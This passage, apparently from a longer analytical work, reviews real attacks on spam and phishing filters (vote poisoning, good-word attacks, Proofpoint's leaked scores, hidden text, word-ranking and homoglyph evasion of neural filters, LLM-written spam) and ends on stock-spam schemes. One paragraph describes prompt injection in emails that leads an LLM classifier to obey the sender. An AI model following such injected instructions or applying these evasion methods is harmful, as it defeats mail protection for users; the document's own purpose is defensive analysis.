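Ramachandran and colleagues developed a method that finds such accounts by grouping them, and it identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised. They put its false positive rate at 0.17%, which would mean 170,000 wrongly flagged accounts among 100 million honest ones. The total is therefore an estimate, but vote gaming was clearly happening on a large scale.

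In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups also regularly reported massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

There is little reason to doubt that the campaigns took place, since this is the operator's own account. But Bursztein did not say how many reports or accounts they involved, or whether they changed what Gmail delivered. He called them attempts and recommended defences, which may suggest that Google contained them, but he did not claim that it had.

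He first recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. With a limit of ten reports per account, a spammer would need 100,000 accounts to submit a million false reports. This limit would stop a spammer with a few hundred accounts, but not one with a network as large as Ramachandran and colleagues described.

He also recommends running a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Unlike the RONI defence, this tests the whole batch of new training data at once, so splitting an attack among many reports would not hide its combined effect. Both defences could miss an attack on one sender or topic that the test messages do not cover.

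Reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein described a black-market post about how to "use Google" to eliminate a competitor, and users of the web forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's mobile app in 2017. Neither example involved email, though the method would be the same.

### Probing and test accounts

Bursztein also described a good-word attack on Gmail. A spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer added a first part full of reputable domain names, which recipients would not see but the filter might count in the message's favour. Bursztein dated the attack only to "a few years back" and did not say how much of the spam got through.

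The spammer could easily have discovered the display rule by sending messages to his own Gmail account. Senders call a mailbox a seed account when they include it in a mailing to see where the message lands. Published evidence that spammers use seed accounts is mostly indirect. Bursztein wrote that attackers constantly probe classifiers with new inputs. He advised providers to limit how many tests each account or address can make, and said that such limits had helped create an active black market in accounts and addresses. But buyers can also use the accounts to send spam or cast false votes, so the market does not show how much testing goes on.

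The evidence is more direct for malicious software. Bursztein described underground services that test a file against all the antivirus programs, and others that automatically disguise files and guarantee they will go undetected.

Senders can also get feedback from recipients. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported in March 2025 that some senders were using CSS, the code that controls an email's appearance, to track recipients' actions and preferences. As with the web bugs in Graham-Cumming's experiment, a message that is opened must have reached somebody. But marketers want the same information, so tracking alone doesn't prove that a sender is probing a filter.

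Even an attacker with plenty of accounts may struggle to interpret the results. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook fights spam. Its system first checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves differently from those of ordinary users. It then examines the content. Each stage may combine several learned models with fixed rules.

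A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which stage caught it. If Facebook removes a post because a new account posted the same text too quickly, changing the words will not help. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that a person is present, or wait, so two identical posts can get different responses. The searches that Lowd and Meek analysed need many queries and a clear answer to each, and the first stage exists partly to stop anyone from sending that many in a short time.

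### Proof Pudding: learning from leaked scores

In 2019 the security researchers Pearce and Landers showed, in a project called Proof Pudding, that a commercial email filter made by the security company Proofpoint revealed much more than a verdict. The project was a demonstration, not a criminal attack, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes it as an exercise by researchers at the firm Silent Break Security.

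The attack worked roughly as follows.

1. Proofpoint's filter wrote spam scores into the headers of the messages it processed. If a message was addressed to somebody who did not exist, another mail server further along could return it to the sender with those headers attached.
2. The researchers collected messages together with their scores.
3. They trained a surrogate model to predict the scores from the text.
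4. They studied the surrogate to find out which words earned favourable scores.
5. They used this knowledge to write messages for the live filter.

A filter's score is far more useful to an attacker than its verdict. If Graham's filter had revealed its log odds, an attacker could have found the weight of the word "shortest" by sending the message that begins "Madam, very sorry to write" with and without it. The message would have scored 0.8 with the word and 3.8 without it, giving a weight of −3.0. Best-N, which uses only verdicts, needed more than 60,000 test messages to rank good words.

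MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, states that an attacker with a copy of the model can write emails that receive better scores. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers also used what they learned to get past the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of its email protection product but disputed its importance, rating its severity 3.7 out of 10. The technical code behind the rating includes a minor loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so Proofpoint treated the flaw as an information leak rather than a way to defeat the filter. The code also lists the flaw as confirmed, with working attack software available.

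Proofpoint said in its defence that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a surrogate would go out of date. The updates would hinder an attacker only if they changed the weights of the words the attacker relied on, and many rules could change without affecting those weights. Proofpoint also said the leaked number was an interim score that it did not use directly to block spam. A better interim score might still have improved the final one, but an attacker could not count on that.

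Its strongest point was that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted scores in real time and separately for each recipient. A surrogate trained on the scores of one recipient's mail might therefore mispredict the scores of another's. Graham wanted everyone to have a personal filter for the same reason. The argument does not apply to customers who used only the older engine.

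Proofpoint advised customers to reject messages to nonexistent recipients before the messages reached another server, and said customers could remove the score headers. Graham-Cumming had given much the same advice about non-delivery reports in 2006, but in Proofpoint's case the reports contained the scores.

### Hidden text in captured mail

Spammers still hide text in emails, as they did in 2003, and Cisco Talos reported an increase in malicious emails with hidden text in January 2025. Its *Too salty to handle* (2025) draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, calls the irrelevant hidden material "salt", and gives examples from captured mail.

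| Company imitated | What the sender hid | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | A friendly sentence about an order | To make the message look legitimate |
| Harbor Freight | French words in an English message | To confuse language detection |
| Norton LifeLock | Invisible characters between the letters of the name | To stop the filter from recognising the name |
| Costco | Large numbers of unnecessary formatting tags | To mislead a filter that counts the tags |

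Talos inferred the entries in the last column from the messages, without seeing the senders' plans. For the French words, it also had evidence of an effect. Microsoft's mail service records in each message's header the language it detects, and Talos concluded from this that the hidden words had caused the service to misidentify the language. A filter that relied on language detection might then have used the wrong rules.

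Invisible characters improve on the old trick of putting spaces between letters, because the recipient sees the name spelled normally. But a filter can learn to treat them as a sign of spam, just as Graham's filter learned to do with "V1agra".

Talos searched mail from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for nine simple ways of hiding content. It charted the results and concluded that hidden content was "far more often found" in spam and other threats than in legitimate mail. The comparison is weakened because the search also counted hidden content that is not filler text. Legitimate marketing mail hides tracking images, and many ordinary emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, one of which is hidden.

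Talos also used only messages that customers had reclassified, so the sample probably contains many that the filter had judged wrongly. Spam that gets through may contain more hidden text than spam in general, if hiding text helps, and wrongly blocked legitimate mail may contain more than other legitimate mail. The chart is therefore good evidence of an association, but it doesn't reliably show what share of all spam contains hidden text.

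Talos also wrote that inserting random characters between keywords greatly increases a campaign's success, but it did not report delivery rates with and without the inserted characters. Talos also showed hidden text changing how a language model interpreted an email, but this was its own test, not an attack it had observed.

Talos suggests removing hidden text before the rest of the filter processes the message. This would deal with all four examples in the table without training the filter on each new phrase. It would not remove good words that the recipient can see, and the filter would have to determine correctly what each mail program displays. The Gmail attachment trick hid text by relying on an unexpected display rule.

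### A hundred evasive phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether real attackers use the methods that researchers study, and in particular whether they use a model's gradients to choose how to change their inputs. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

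They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare web pages visually and find login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated or belonged to the 40 most targeted websites. It marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been designed to evade the detector. They discarded the rest of the 4,600 as merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

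The researchers then noted which tricks each of the 100 pages used.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model. Many disrupt the software that reads text in images, and phishers had used similar methods for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers were probably guessing, and that easy methods worked well enough that attackers didn't need harder ones.

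The 100 pages confused the detector, but they did not necessarily all get past it. The original study reports only that the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 cases and that analysts had to check them, although *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) calls those cases false negatives.

A change that helps a phishing page evade the detector can also put off the intended victim, just as too many good words can in spam. Yuan and colleagues showed phishing and legitimate pages to 470 people, who knew that the study was about phishing. Participants recognised the real evasive pages, drawn from the collection of 100, more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Among pages that the researchers had altered themselves, participants recognised 83% to 87% of those with spelling mistakes as phishing, but only 27% to 58% of those with small images added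 at the bottom. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) also found that people noticed changes to text.

### Why the research looks different

Most academic work did not study filters in service. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on a real system.

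Images are popular partly because they are easy to alter. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing an arbitrary part of a malicious program may stop it from working. Text is also harder to alter than images, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, and the altered sentence still has to persuade someone.

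Research also tends to measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, but a 2021 contest showed that this measure is incomplete. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a phishing probability, and the number of queries decided ties. Four teams evaded every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

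The winning team of two used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, finished on day 12. Counted in calendar days, the winners took up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the third-place team, although the winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. They had planned to train a surrogate but dropped the plan because it needed too many queries, and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, which used far more queries but perhaps much less labour.

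In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating one successful disguise is easier than building a tool that produces many varied ones. He said the disguises need to have no obvious common feature, since a filter could learn to recognise anything they shared. He also asked why a defender should prioritise such attacks when more common ones already got through.

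### Whether better attacks go unseen

Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim to have proved that attackers never compute gradients, and wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in slides for a 2023 conference talk. A finished page or message seldom shows how its author made it. A spam email would look the same whether the spammer guessed ten good words or found them with test messages.

The sample of 100 pages also favoured imperfect attacks, because every page came from a case in which the detector was uncertain. It left out pages that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, which are what a careful attacker would aim for. Biggio and colleagues had advised attackers to continue well past the detector's threshold.

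Suppose all 100 pages came from guesswork. If a more advanced method had produced 3% of the evasive pages in the analysts' queue, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. If advanced attacks were also only a tenth as likely as simple ones to enter the queue, they would make up about 24% of all evasive pages. The sample can't rule out a share that large, but it provides no evidence for one either.

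Some attacks that pass every filter come to light only because recipients report them. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied reported phishing messages from five companies over ten months. All the messages had evaded the companies' security systems. Such a collection avoids the bias towards mail that a filter flagged, but it leaves out messages that also deceived the recipient.

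Attackers can search systematically without gradients, so showing that they do not compute gradients would not show that they only guess. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested the part of Gmail that looks for malicious files. They considered an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the best result. First-N is also methodical and uses no gradients.

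Direct evidence was still lacking in at least one neighbouring field, network intrusion detection, in May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a detector. The paper argued that such attacks are impractical because outsiders cannot see the model and the detectors are not designed to answer their queries. The second reason is weaker for email, where attackers can easily open accounts to test a filter.

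There is still fairly strong reason to think that mass spammers use simple methods. A campaign has to reach many people to make money, and some of them will report it, so a much better method would be hard to hide for long. The provider would see the extra complaints even if it could not tell how the spammer had chosen the words. A targeted attack could be harder to detect because it may involve only a few messages. If a poisoned filter hid one company's bid from a customer, the customer would not report it, because nobody there would know the bid had arrived.

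## Attacks on neural and language-model filters, 2017 to 2026

A naive Bayes filter gives the word "shortest" the same weight wherever it appears in a message. Neural filters can use word order and context, so "free" may count differently in "free holiday" and "are you free on Tuesday?" An attacker facing such a filter can't rely on one fixed weight for each word, as the simulated spammer in the Hotmail experiments could.

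Many studies report that neural and language-model filters become much less accurate when researchers alter the text. An attack is useful to a spammer only if the altered message still persuades its reader and the attack takes a practical number of queries. Most researchers attack a model that sees only the text, but a mail service can also check the sender's reputation and the links in a message.

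### Why added words still count

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six neural filters that combine words in different ways.

| Filter | How it combines the words |
|---|---|
| Dense network | Connects every word position to every unit of the next layer |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | Looks for patterns in groups of three words and keeps the strongest match for each pattern |
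| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Processes the words in order and carries information forward |
| Attention | An LSTM that also learns which positions deserve more weight |
| Transformer | Compares every word with every other, then averages the results |
| DistilBERT | A small transformer that had already learned from a large amount of general text |

All six filters use the whole message, so added text can still change the result. One added phrase can strongly match a pattern typical of ham in the CNN, and every added word contributes to the average in the transformer. The first five filters also accept at most 350 words, so enough padding could get the sales pitch cut off, depending on which end of a long message the filter drops.

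Good words also still worked against the older filters. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Gu and colleagues greatly reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter by adding a single word to text messages. Text messages are short, so the added word had few others to outweigh.

### Ranking words by their effect

Most attacks on neural text classifiers use some version of the same search.

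1. Submit the message and record its spam score.
2. Remove one word, or replace it with a marker for an unknown word, and submit the message again. Do this for every word.
3. Change the word whose removal lowered the score most.
4. Submit the changed message. Stop if the verdict has changed, and otherwise change the next word on the list.

If F is the filter's score, step 2 calculates:

effect of a word = F(original message) − F(message without the word)

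The message "Madam, very sorry to write, but this investment is valuable" shows how the ranking works. With Graham's weights and a threshold of 0.9, the search gives these results.

| Word removed | Spam probability | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | |
| madam | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| investment | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| valuable | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| very | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| sorry | 1.00 | −0.02 |

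The attacker changes "madam" first. If the filter has never seen the new spelling and treats it as neutral, the probability falls to 0.30 and the search ends after 12 queries: one for the original message, one for each of its ten words and one for the changed version. A 300-word message would take at least 302. In a neural filter, a word's effect also depends on the words around it, so the attacker has to rank the words again for each new message.

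The larger obstacle is that the search requires scores, and a mail provider normally reveals only a verdict. If a message scores far above the threshold, removing any one word leaves it blocked. The attacker would then need a leak like Proofpoint's, a surrogate model, or a starting message close to the threshold.

### Changed letters and substituted words

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, a version of the search that ranks words by influence and then changes a few letters in the most influential ones. On eight text datasets, including spam and reviews, it reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for an LSTM that took whole words as input and 48% for a CNN that took single characters.

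A misspelling turns a known word into an unknown one for a filter with a fixed vocabulary. The same trick had failed against Graham's filter, which learned the misspellings, but the neural models in these tests did not learn from the attack. Attackers must also keep the text readable, and Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019) pointed out in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that too many misspellings can destroy its meaning.

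*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces influential words with others of similar meaning. An altered text counts as a success only if it meets two conditions:

label of altered text ≠ label of original, and similarity of the two texts ≥ ε

Here ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. A program calculates the similarity, so a text can pass this check and still sound odd to a person. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) presented a later attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time, changed fewer words than TextFooler and made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors. Some of its substitutes were still not synonyms, and querying the model for every word made it slow.

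These word-substitution attacks were developed for general text classification. A spammer can probably tolerate a clumsy sentence but has to keep the product name and the link intact.

### Characters that look the same

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues exploited the difference between the characters a computer stores and the text it displays. They used four kinds of change that a reader cannot see on the screen.

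- Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a".
- Invisible characters occupy a place in the stored text but display nothing.
- Reordering characters make the screen show letters in a different order from the stored one.
- Deletion characters remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

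Language models first divide text into tokens. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the attack on fact-checking systems, explains that the changes mainly disrupt this step. A word with one foreign letter is no longer in the vocabulary, so the model receives an unknown-word marker or the wrong fragments. The attack often changed names and main verbs, which mattered most to the verdict.

The attacker chooses the changes using differential evolution, a search that starts with several random sets of changes and combines them into new sets. The attacker then keeps the sets that most lower the model's score for the correct answer, within a limit on the total number of changes. This requires access to the model's scores but no knowledge of its internals.

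Boucher and colleagues found that three changes were enough to make most of the models they tested practically useless, and that the attack worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. Success against these various language-processing systems does not show that the same message would get past Gmail or Outlook. Spammers do use invisible characters, as Talos showed with its Norton LifeLock example.

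A program can easily detect look-alike and invisible characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character codes, publishes one list of characters meant to look identical and another of characters that people commonly confuse. A filter can normalize text by using these lists to convert each look-alike to a standard letter, and by deleting invisible characters before it divides the text into tokens.

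A filter should not block every message that contains such characters. Some invisible characters control how letters join, and the reordering characters exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. But a foreign letter in the middle of an English brand name rarely has an innocent explanation, so keeping a record of the filter's corrections helps identify spam.

Large language models do part of this correction. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular models recognise many homoglyphs, but most failed to identify one version of the digit 7 that people could easily read. The researchers asked the models to identify the character and did not test its effect on spam verdicts.

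### Six filters and three mail collections

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on the same filters. They used 9,354 messages from SpamAssassin, 33,716 from Enron and 75,419 from TREC 2007, training the filters on 80% of each set and testing them on the rest. Without an attack, every filter was between 97% and 99.9% accurate.

The researchers chose words to change in three ways. The replace-one score is the calculation described above, which took hours on a whole mail collection. The "spam weight" of a word is the score that the LSTM filter gives to a message consisting of that word alone:

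spam weight of a word = F(word)

This takes one query per distinct word, and the attacker can reuse the answers for every message, much like a First-N list. Generating these attacks took less than a minute. Attention weights are internal to the attention filter and show which words it relied on, so an outsider would need a surrogate model to obtain them.

The study calculated both the replace-one scores and the spam weights on the LSTM, so the results for the other five filters measure how well the attacks transferred. Training all six filters on the same mail favoured the attacker.

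The table gives accuracy on the Enron test mail with words chosen by spam weight. The word attacks changed 3% of the words in the collection, and the letter attack inserted letters equal to 30% of each chosen word's length. The last column shows the effect of adding a legitimate sentence to each spam and a spam sentence to each legitimate message.

| Filter | No attack | Unknown-word marker | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters inserted | Sentences added |
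|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 85.3% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 60.4% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 57.8% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 87.6% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 53.7% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 69.2% |

Replacing words with synonyms preserves the meaning best, but it did the least damage, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym and so less text changed. The LSTM's large losses are unsurprising because the attack was prepared on that model.

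### Most of the errors were blocked ham

The attacks mainly caused the filters to mistake ham for spam. The study attributes the filters' low accuracy to the reverse error, but its published tables swap the columns for correctly caught spam and correctly delivered ham, as a comparison with the size of the test sets confirms. With the columns corrected, the LSTM filter in the unknown-word test blocked 3,006 of 3,247 legitimate messages and missed 3 of 3,497 spam messages, compared with 58 missed before the attack.

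*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, 2024), the master's thesis behind the study, contains the most extreme case. The same attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy on SpamAssassin mail from 99.5% to 32.0%, although the filter caught all 477 spam messages.

The researchers altered the legitimate messages (ham) as well as the spam. They meant to change spammy words in spam and innocent words in ham, but judging by the counts, the attack seems to have removed innocent words from both. That would explain why the filters blocked far more ham and, in most cases, missed less spam. A spammer cannot edit other people's email, so these results are weak evidence about evasion.

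The share of spam each filter missed is a better measure. The next table gives this share for the Enron mail when the attack replaced words with the unknown-word marker.

| Filter | No attack | Words chosen by spam weight | By replace-one score | By attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Dense | 2.0% | 0.1% | 48.1% | 29.9% |
| CNN | 1.0% | 0.4% | 36.1% | 15.9% |
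| Attention | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Transformer | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.3% |

Of the three methods, spam weights worked worst for a spammer, although Hotoğlu and colleagues recommended them as the fastest and most damaging. The slower replace-one score got almost half of the spam past the dense network and more than a third past the CNN.

No type of filter was reliably safe. On SpamAssassin mail, the replace-one attack made DistilBERT miss 44% of the spam and the transformer 43%, while the dense network missed 3%. A provider that relied on the Enron results alone could easily have chosen a vulnerable filter.

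A spammer also cannot type the filter's internal marker for an unknown word, but a misspelling would have the same effect on the five filters with a fixed list of words. DistilBERT usually splits an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments, so its results for misspellings are more realistic. When the researchers inserted letters into words chosen by attention weight, DistilBERT missed 4.2% of the Enron spam, and the other filters missed between 2.7% and 10.5%.

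Even those messages might not have worked on people. At the 30% setting, swapping letters turned "localhost" into "loclhoast", and deleting letters turned it into "lclhst". The phishing study by Yuan and colleagues found that people recognised most pages with spelling mistakes as fraudulent. Hotoğlu and colleagues did not show their altered messages to readers, and acknowledged that it was hard to verify whether a changed email was still spam.

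The filters were also simpler than a mail service's. The researchers removed links, numbers and punctuation before classification, so the filters could not have detected a suspicious web address.

### Adding whole sentences

Adding a sentence is the closest equivalent of a good-word attack, and it leaves the sales pitch unchanged. In the Enron test, the combined attack reduced accuracy to between 54% and 88%. The DistilBERT figure of 69.2% matches a result listed for the dense network, so it may be a copying error. However, DistilBERT's results for the separate attacks imply nearly the same value.

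It is harder to tell how much of this loss a spammer could cause. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam can change only the verdicts on spam, but for most filters the published counts show changed verdicts on ham. The labels of the two attacks may have been swapped for some filters.

The effect varied widely between collections. On SpamAssassin mail, the CNN's accuracy fell to 84.5%, while the other filters stayed above 90%. On TREC 2007, the dense network fell to 51.2%, while DistilBERT was still at 98.4%. A spammer who prepared such sentences on one collection would have little idea how well they would work elsewhere.

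### Spam written by a language model

A spammer can have a language model write a new message instead of altering an existing one. Hotoğlu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, then ran them through the filters trained on Enron mail.

| Filter | Spam caught | Ham blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.6% | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| Dense | 7.0% | 42.6% | 32.2% |
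| CNN | 7.0% | 28.0% | 39.5% |
| Attention | 5.6% | 26.0% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 7.6% | 28.4% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 98.0% | 56.0% | 71.0% |

Five of the filters missed more than 92% of the spam, even though the study's examples were obvious. One offered half-price goods and a free phone, and another offered a free holiday in the Maldives.

These filters were more likely to block a legitimate message than a spam message, so they did worse than random guessing. Their training mail was decades old, and its legitimate messages came from employees of one energy company. The test included no recent human-written spam, so it cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from that of newer subjects and style. Hotoğlu and colleagues suspected that the old training mail contributed to the poor results.

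DistilBERT caught nearly all the spam, probably because it was pretrained on much more varied text. It also blocked more than half of the legitimate messages, which users would not accept. A provider could try raising the threshold for blocking a message, but the study does not report how much spam the filter would then miss.

*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, found that detection rates depend on both the detector and the model that writes the messages. On one set of phishing emails written by DeepSeek, the detector SecureNet caught 7.4%, while XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, caught 87.8%.

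The review also compared three ways of rewriting phishing emails: free rewriting that keeps names and details consistent, synonym replacement, and rewriting by fixed rules. Detectors that rely on surface wording may catch emails rewritten one way but miss those rewritten another. Even with the same prompts, different language models worded the instructions to the victim differently, which affected detection. A test on one model's phishing emails therefore cannot establish how much rewriting lowers detection in general.

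### Language models as filters

A large language model can also classify email without special training if the operator gives it the message and asks whether it is phishing. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models can detect phishing emails that imitate a legitimate style and so get past conventional filters. These emails may still ask for something the supposed sender would never request.

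*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and reported accuracy above 90%. This accuracy is useful for a second opinion but may be too low for a filter used alone, since Graham thought blocking even 1.16% of legitimate mail was enough to deter users.

The study also found that attackers could exploit the models with altered text, messages in other languages, and prompt injection, which is text given to a language model as data but written to act as an instruction. If an email includes a sentence telling a naive Bayes filter to deliver it, the filter just counts the words. A general-purpose language model receives the operator's request and the email as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction from the sender.

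A sender can hide that instruction from the reader in the same ways that spammers hide other text. Removing hidden text, as Talos recommends, would help, but the sender could also put the instruction in the visible part of a long email. DistilBERT is less exposed to this attack because, as a filter, it only produces a spam score and does not follow instructions.

The best evidence that pretrained language models resist older attacks comes from Hotoğlu's results for TREC 2007. When the attack replaced words chosen by replace-one score, DistilBERT's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%, while the accuracy of the transformer trained from scratch fell from 98.5% to 78.2%. The attack changed 0.3% of the words, a tenth of the share it changed in the other collections. DistilBERT missed 44% of the spam in SpamAssassin, so its resistance on TREC 2007 can't safely be credited to pretraining alone.

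### Cleaning the text and retraining

Normalization counters disguised characters by restoring the original word, but it does little against a well-written new message, which has nothing to restore. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) introduced a detector based on more thorough text cleaning and tested it against four automated attacks. Without those attacks, its accuracy was 94.26% and its F1 score, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged messages that are phishing, was 84.39%.

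Most of the test mail was probably legitimate, given the gap between the two numbers. If the F1 score refers to the phishing class, phishing made up between 16% and 21% of the mail, and a filter that delivered everything would have been right about 80% of the time. The detector clearly did better than such a filter, but by a smaller margin than the 94% figure might suggest.

Adversarial training means retraining a filter on correctly labelled attack messages, as Lowd and Meek did with good words. Hotoğlu and colleagues suggested using their attacks this way but did not measure the benefit. The *SoK* results are a reason for caution, because a detector trained on one model's phishing may not recognise another's.

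In 2007, Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge proposed a defence against added text that divides each email into segments and looks for spam in each one. Suppose the spam threshold is 2.2, a pitch scores 3.8, and the legitimate paragraph after it scores −5. Together they score −1.2 and get through, but the pitch alone exceeds the threshold. A spammer can respond by mixing the good words into the pitch, though that leaves less room for the sales message. Long legitimate emails also have more segments that could look like spam.

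*SoK* recommends detectors that identify what a message asks the recipient to do, since rewriting usually leaves the request in place. A phishing email has to ask for a click, a payment, a password or a reply. Many legitimate emails ask for the same things, so such a detector still has to check who sent the message and where its links lead.

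## False news and stock prices, 2000 to 2026

Some spam recommends a cheap share instead of asking readers to click a link or send money. The spammer buys the share before sending the email, then sells when readers who believe it buy through their own brokers and push up the price. Traders call this scheme "pump and dump". For it to work, the email has to get past a spam filter and then move the share price.

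### Spam that promoted shares

Spam that promotes shares contains less for a filter to check than most spam, because it needs no web address. Readers can identify the stock from the company's name or trading symbol. By 2006 many spammers were also sending the recommendation as a picture, which left almost no text for filters that examined only words.

In *Spam Works* (2007), Frieder and Zittrain compared more than 75,000 spam emails promoting shares, sent between January 2004 and July 2005, with trading in those shares. The shares were on the Pink Sheets, a quotation system used mainly by small companies. A promoted share had a 70% chance of being the most actively traded in the sample on a day with spam, compared with 4% on a day without it.

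For the more heavily promoted shares, a spammer who bought the day before the emails went out and sold on the busiest day of the campaign would have earned 4.29% on average, before trading costs. A recipient who bought on the busiest day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost about 5.5%.

The emails may not have caused all the spammer's gain, because prices had already risen in the days before heavy spamming. Frieder and Zittrain thought spammers either chose shares that were already rising or pushed prices up with their own purchases. The jump in trading on the days the emails were sent is harder to explain without them.

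Böhme and Holz had published an event study of the same practice in 2006, *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets*. An event study compares a share's return around a given date with the return that the rest of the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share rises 3% on a day when its usual relation to the market predicts 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. Böhme and Holz found that both trading volume and market value responded to stock spam.

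These campaigns caused spam filters to misclassify their messages and misled people about what a company was worth. Some buyers may have recognised the scheme and hoped to sell before the price fell.

Share promotion later moved to social media. *Cashtag Piggybacking* (Cresci and colleagues, 2019) examined nine million tweets about shares traded in the United States. A cashtag is a company's trading symbol with a dollar sign in front. Groups of automated accounts were posting the cashtags of obscure companies beside those of popular ones. Anyone searching for the popular company would then see the obscure one too, and a program that counted mentions would record a burst of interest in both. Of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets, a detection program classified 71% as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% within a few months. The researchers inferred the purpose from the pattern of posts,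 so the study is better evidence that the practice existed than that anyone profited from it.

### The Emulex press release

The best-documented case of someone profiting from a false story predates these studies. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a California technology company, at an average of $80. In a short sale, the trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Instead, the price rose above $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000.

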